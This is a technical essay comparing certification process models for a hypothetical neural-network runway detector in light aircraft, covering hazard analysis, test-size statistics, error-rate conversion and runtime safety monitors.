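Suppose a company wants approval for a runway detector for light aircraft, much like the landing system in EASA's example. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software turns the result into guidance on the pilot's display. The network is frozen, the detector works only by day, and the pilot flies the aircraft throughout. EASA would put the detector at level 1, the level for AI that assists people.

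If the detector misses a runway, the display stays blank, which is a minor failure. Misleading guidance, for example towards a taxiway or a straight road, is more dangerous, so safety engineers rate it as a major failure. The detector therefore needs assurance level C and may give misleading guidance no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

The table shows the detector under eleven process models. TR 5469 has no row because it sorts AI into classes and does not set out a series of steps.

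| Process model | Starting document | Data | What ends training | Evidence on the finished model | Hazard analysis | Who judges | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines | Problem definition and measure of success | Under document control, like the rest of the project | The best of several models meets the specification | Test results, error bars, a monitor for novel images | A safety argument sets the minimum accuracy | A software assessor | Validate again, retrain if necessary |
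| Nested-loop model | Requirements with an accuracy target | Training and test images, chosen before the architecture | The network meets the target | Error on held-back images | None | The customer | No rule |
| NASA's F-15 guide | System requirements and a network specification | Must cover every relevant variable | A stopping rule that verifiers have checked | Largest and average errors, sensitivity, simulator and flight tests | Not among the guide's additions | NASA's verifiers | Confirm that a reused network has the same weights |
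| York lifecycle | Incomplete requirements and experts' rules | Examples that fill the gaps between rules | The error is small and every rule is within its limits | Readable rules that comply with the limits | Before training, and again on the learned rules | An assessor, from a safety case | Rules may adjust within fixed limits |
| Level D workflow | Requirements in ordinary text | System engineers' job, outside the software standard | System engineers accept the network | Tests of the program against the text requirements | At system level; sets the assurance level | The aviation authority | No rule of its own |
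| EASA's W-shaped process | Requirements and operational design domain | Three sets, with an independent check of coverage | The network reaches levels set in advance | Test scores, stability, robustness and a generalisation bound | At system level; reopened if the domain shrinks | EASA | New approval |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | System requirements for the component | Data requirements and an exact description of the processing | The model meets its own requirements | Test results; comparison of installed and trained models | At system level; excludes anything above level C | An authority that accepts the standard | New approval |
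| AMLAS | System safety requirements | A separate team holds the verification data | A candidate passes the internal tests | Independent test results within a safety argument | Beforehand, for the whole system | Whoever reviews the safety case | Monitoring may reopen the requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Vehicle safety requirements | Seven-part dataset lifecycle | The model meets the AI safety requirements | Tests of model, AI system and vehicle; an assurance argument | For the vehicle, then for the causes of the model's errors | An evaluator of the argument and the approval authority | New approval before return to service |
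| Safe MLOps | Domain analysis and safety requirements | Includes new data from service | The network passes automated checks | Regenerated reports; simulated, field and shadow tests | One of three linked cycles | An independent assessor, for every release | Another round of the same cycles |
| FDA change plan | An authorised device and a list of planned changes | Rules for collecting and using new data | The new version meets the plan's thresholds | The tests named in the plan | Benefits and risks of each planned change | The FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for each update | Release without a new submission, if the plan covers it |

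Many of these differences would not affect an assessor's decision. For example, a company could collect the same images with the same labels under a seven-part dataset lifecycle or a single data management step.

### Differences that could change the decision

Some of the models do not work for this detector. The York lifecycle needs rules that people can read, and nobody can write useful rules about single pixels. NASA's engineers compared their pre-trained network with a table of correct answers, and no such table exists for camera images. Under the level D workflow, a single network cannot meet the level C objectives on traceability and coverage, so the company would have to add a second, different network. EASA replaces those objectives with others on data and training and accepts ML components at level C, so a network that fails under the level D workflow could pass under EASA's scheme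 with the same test results.

Without a hazard analysis, a customer could make the opposite mistake and approve a dangerous detector. Suppose two networks each make 100 mistakes on 10,000 test images. The first misses 95 runways and reports 5 that do not exist, while the second misses 5 and reports 95 that do not exist. Both are 99 per cent accurate, so a customer using the nested-loop model might accept either. An assessor with a hazard analysis would reject the second because 95 of its mistakes are false runways, which are the dangerous kind.

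The same distinction affects which known faults are acceptable. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, an installed model can qualify with open problem reports, which record unresolved faults. An assessor might accept a detector that is known to miss snow-covered runways, since a blank display is only a minor failure, but would find it much harder to accept one that is known to mistake taxiways for runways.

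The strength of a test score as evidence depends on who had access to the test images. For an assessor, 98 per cent at airports the developers had never seen could be better evidence than 99 per cent on the developers' own test set. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the aviation company Xwing recommended in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that an independent party collect the final test images. At a minimum, they wanted the images to come from separate flights, and a way to verify that none had been used in training. They designed this for a network that detects other aircraft but thought the same reasoning applied to runways. AMLAS also calls for a separate team, while under the nested-loop model the developer keeps the test images.

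A similar system has been through flight tests of this kind. In an announcement carried by AVweb (2022), Daedalean reported on a joint study with the FAA to assess the W-shaped process, saying that its landing system identified runways both in and outside its training data.

The models also differ in what the company can do once it finds a weakness. After a winter in service, it might want to retrain the network on images of snow-covered runways. Under EASA's process or the joint standard, the retrained network needs a new approval, and the company may decide the improvement is not worth the cost. Under a plan like the FDA's, it could install the new version without another approval, as long as the plan listed the change and the network passed the agreed tests.

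### Stretching models from other industries

None of the aviation schemes in the table offers such advance approval. A plan written for medical devices would also depend on the pilot catching errors the way a radiologist does. A radiologist reads every X-ray, whether or not the program flags it, and can take several minutes over a doubtful one, but a pilot on final approach may have only seconds to notice that the guidance is wrong.

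The automotive model is a poor fit because one assumption about pilots, made on a scale meant for drivers, could change the rating by two levels. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate an event partly by how easily someone can avoid the harm. For misleading guidance, they might choose S2 for severity and, because every flight ends in a landing, E4 for exposure. If they assume that pilots will easily notice the mistake (C1), the total is 7, or ASIL A. If they assume that pilots will rarely notice it (C3), the total is 9, or ASIL C.

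The railway process transfers better, since the company could run a new version in shadow mode on ordinary flights. But developers can film all of a train's known route in every season, while a light aircraft may land at an airfield that appears in none of the images.

AMLAS needs no stretching, and safety engineers in aviation can take the acceptable failure rate from the FAA's limits.

### The Overarching Properties and an aircraft's lights

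An applicant can also try to persuade an authority without following fixed steps. A working group developed the Overarching Properties with NASA and the FAA for this purpose. The three properties are intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the implementation matches the specification in all foreseeable operating conditions) and innocuity (any part of the implementation that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm).

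To argue intent for the runway detector, the company would have to settle whether "runway" includes grass strips. Correctness would depend on whether the network finds the specified runways in the specified conditions. For innocuity, the company would have to consider what else the network has learned from its images and whether any of it could do harm.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) objected in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* that this freedom makes the properties harder to enforce, because they come without a clear checklist. They also saw little sign that industry had adopted the properties.

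*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), from the University of Stuttgart, applies both the Overarching Properties and EASA's concept paper to one system, ADIMA. The system identifies what is connected to an aircraft's electronics by measuring how voltage varies with current. One network recognises LED lights of four colours, and an autoencoder rejects unfamiliar devices. For the training and validation data, the team measured 20 LEDs of each colour, 20 times each. The cabin lighting version is at level D, and the emergency lighting version is at level A.

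The team listed 13 of EASA's objectives, or parts of them, as not covered. Seven of these do not apply at level D. The team set aside everything on human factors, explainability and ethics because the crew never interacts with the system. It also found that the number of objectives hardly changes between levels D and A, although a failure at level A could be catastrophic.

For the Overarching Properties, the team wrote an argument for the level A version, looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and found several. It could not show that it had listed every relevant operating condition, gathered enough test data, or found every source of unintended behaviour. These gaps overlap with those it found under EASA's guidance, where it had no reliable method for showing that the data was adequate. The Overarching Properties made it easier to tailor the evidence to a small system,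 but the authority must first agree to the method.

ADIMA's results show why an assessor should compare tests with the written requirements. The requirement for judging an LED's health specified 5 per cent false positives and less than 1 per cent false negatives. In tests, the autoencoder classed 14 per cent of new LEDs as aged and 16.5 per cent of aged LEDs as new. Luettig and colleagues consider both results acceptable, partly because an aged LED still works. If they are right, the requirement should distinguish aged LEDs from broken ones.

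They also classify the network's weights as a parameter file, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues needed assessors not to classify them that way. This classification requires developers to verify all of the network's behaviour. Developers might manage this for ADIMA's tiny networks, but not for a runway detector with millions of weights.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a paper by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart for a German aerospace congress in 2025, applies the W-shaped process from a draft of ARP6983/ED-324 to two hypothetical military systems. One locates aircraft approaching a tanker to refuel and is at level D. The other identifies military targets for a human operator and is at level E, the level for failures with no effect on safety.

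They concluded that the process could work for both, although they did not compare it with any other. Secrecy was the main difficulty. If a customer cannot reveal where and how it will use a system, developers may define the wrong operational design domain and then collect the wrong data. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, for example with decoys.

A reviewer could find a gap in the study's requirements by tracing them. The target recogniser has to work in deserts, mountains, cities and forests, and on coasts, but the data requirements split the images equally among five settings: snow, forest, sea, mountains or rocks, and cities. Unless deserts count as rocks, the data will contain no deserts. The data requirements for a runway detector could omit grass strips or island airports in the same way.

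### How far tests alone can go

The question of how much data is enough has an exact answer if a detector passes every one of a series of independent trials. If it fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

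For small *p*, this is close to 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The last column of the table assumes that each trial is one landing approach and that the company has ten test aircraft that each fly 20 approaches a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Approaches without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days |
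| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 41,000 years |

If the aircraft lands once per flight hour, the limit for misleading guidance is one in 100,000 approaches. To show that it meets this limit, the company would need four years of test flights without any misleading guidance. A test planned to allow one failure would require about 474,000 approaches.

A detector that meets the limit can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 approaches without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit.

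Aviation authorities accept much smaller trials for automatic landing systems. Luettig and colleagues cite European rules that allow an applicant to fly at least 46 successful approaches, for a confidence level of 90 per cent. That many successes rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent. The rules also set a target probability of one in a million that an aircraft touches down too close to the start of the runway, so other evidence has to show that the system meets that target.

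The rules also allow a test with 30 approaches if the applicant records how far each landing deviates from the ideal. Measurements carry more information than passes and failures. Suppose the aircraft touches down 400 metres past the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 70 metres, and must land at least 60 metres past it. If the distances follow a bell curve, the chance of landing too short is about 6 in 10 million. But this result is sensitive to the standard deviation, and 30 landings could not rule out one of 80 metres, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 100,000.

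The company could use this method for small errors in where the detector places runway edges. It would not work for misleading guidance, because mistaking a road for a runway is a different kind of error from drawing an edge a metre too far left. Measurements from ordinary approaches do not show how often the detector mistakes a road for a runway.

### From images to flight hours

Developers usually measure errors per image, while the FAA's limits are per flight hour. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how the errors are distributed and what the rest of the system does with them.

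Suppose the network reports a false runway in 1 of every 10,000 images, and the camera takes 1,200 images during a two-minute approach. The same error rate could mean very different things for the pilot:

| How the false runways occur | Approaches with misleading guidance |
|---|---|
| Independently, and the display reacts to a single image | About 11 in 100 |
| Independently, and the software waits for five in a row | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |
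| In every image of an affected approach, and in no others | 1 in 10,000 |

The middle row is as unrealistic as the assumption of independent misses was for Pai's sign warning, because a road that looks like a runway in one image will probably look like one in the next five. The last row is closer to the case an assessor should worry about, and in that case the five-image rule makes no difference.

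Engineers then have to convert approaches into flight hours. A light aircraft on a three-hour trip lands once, while a student practising landings may make six approaches in an hour. If 1 approach in 10,000 is misleading, there will be about 3 cases in 100,000 flight hours for the traveller and 60 for the student. Both exceed the limit of 1, but the student's rate is much higher even though the network is the same. The company therefore has to state how people will use the aircraft before anyone can judge its test results.

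### What a monitor can take over

Designers can lower the reliability required of the network by adding a safeguard. For example, a conventional program could compare each reported runway with the aircraft's satellite position and a database of airports. If this monitor blocks 99 of every 100 false runways, the network may report a false runway on one in 1,000 approaches instead of one in 100,000. The company can then test the network with 2,995 approaches, which takes 15 days instead of four years. It also has to test the monitor, and blocking 299 different false runways without a mistake would be enough to confirm the 99 per cent rate.

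The false runways in that test have to resemble the ones the network reports. Suppose the monitor accepts anything within 200 metres of a runway in the database, to allow for errors in position. It would then accept a taxiway 150 metres from the runway, and taxiways are among the things a network is most likely to confuse with runways. If taxiways that close make up half of the network's false runways, the monitor can stop at most the other half. The network must then achieve a rate of about one false runway in 50,000 approaches, which takes 150,000 approaches to confirm.

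A second network has the same weakness. If two networks each report a false runway in one approach in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will do so in one approach in a million. If one in ten of the first network's mistakes also fools the second, both will do so in one approach in 10,000. Luettig and colleagues note that nobody has proved that networks can stay independent, or that a system can reliably tell which part has failed. They want standards bodies to examine whether designers may combine ML components of a lower level to reach a higher one, as they do with conventional equipment. EASA already forbids this inside a single ML component.

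ADIMA gives some evidence about monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. When the team connected motors or left sockets empty, the classifier always output an LED colour, usually with complete confidence, so its confidence was useless as a warning. The autoencoder detected these cases. However, the autoencoder missed a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one, and the classifier misidentified it. An image monitor could similarly miss a taxiway, because taxiways look so much like runways.

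One alternative is to monitor the network's internal values. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate key points on runways and broke its internal values into parts that people can interpret. They argue that developers should at least show that the network separates content (what is in the scene) from style (how the scene looks), and that its predictions depend mainly on content. In flight, their monitor checks the same internal values for signs that an image is outside the model's scope.

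This might catch cases that a monitor of the raw image would miss. To count it towards the safety target, the company would still need to measure what share of false runways it stops, on taxiways as well as on roads.
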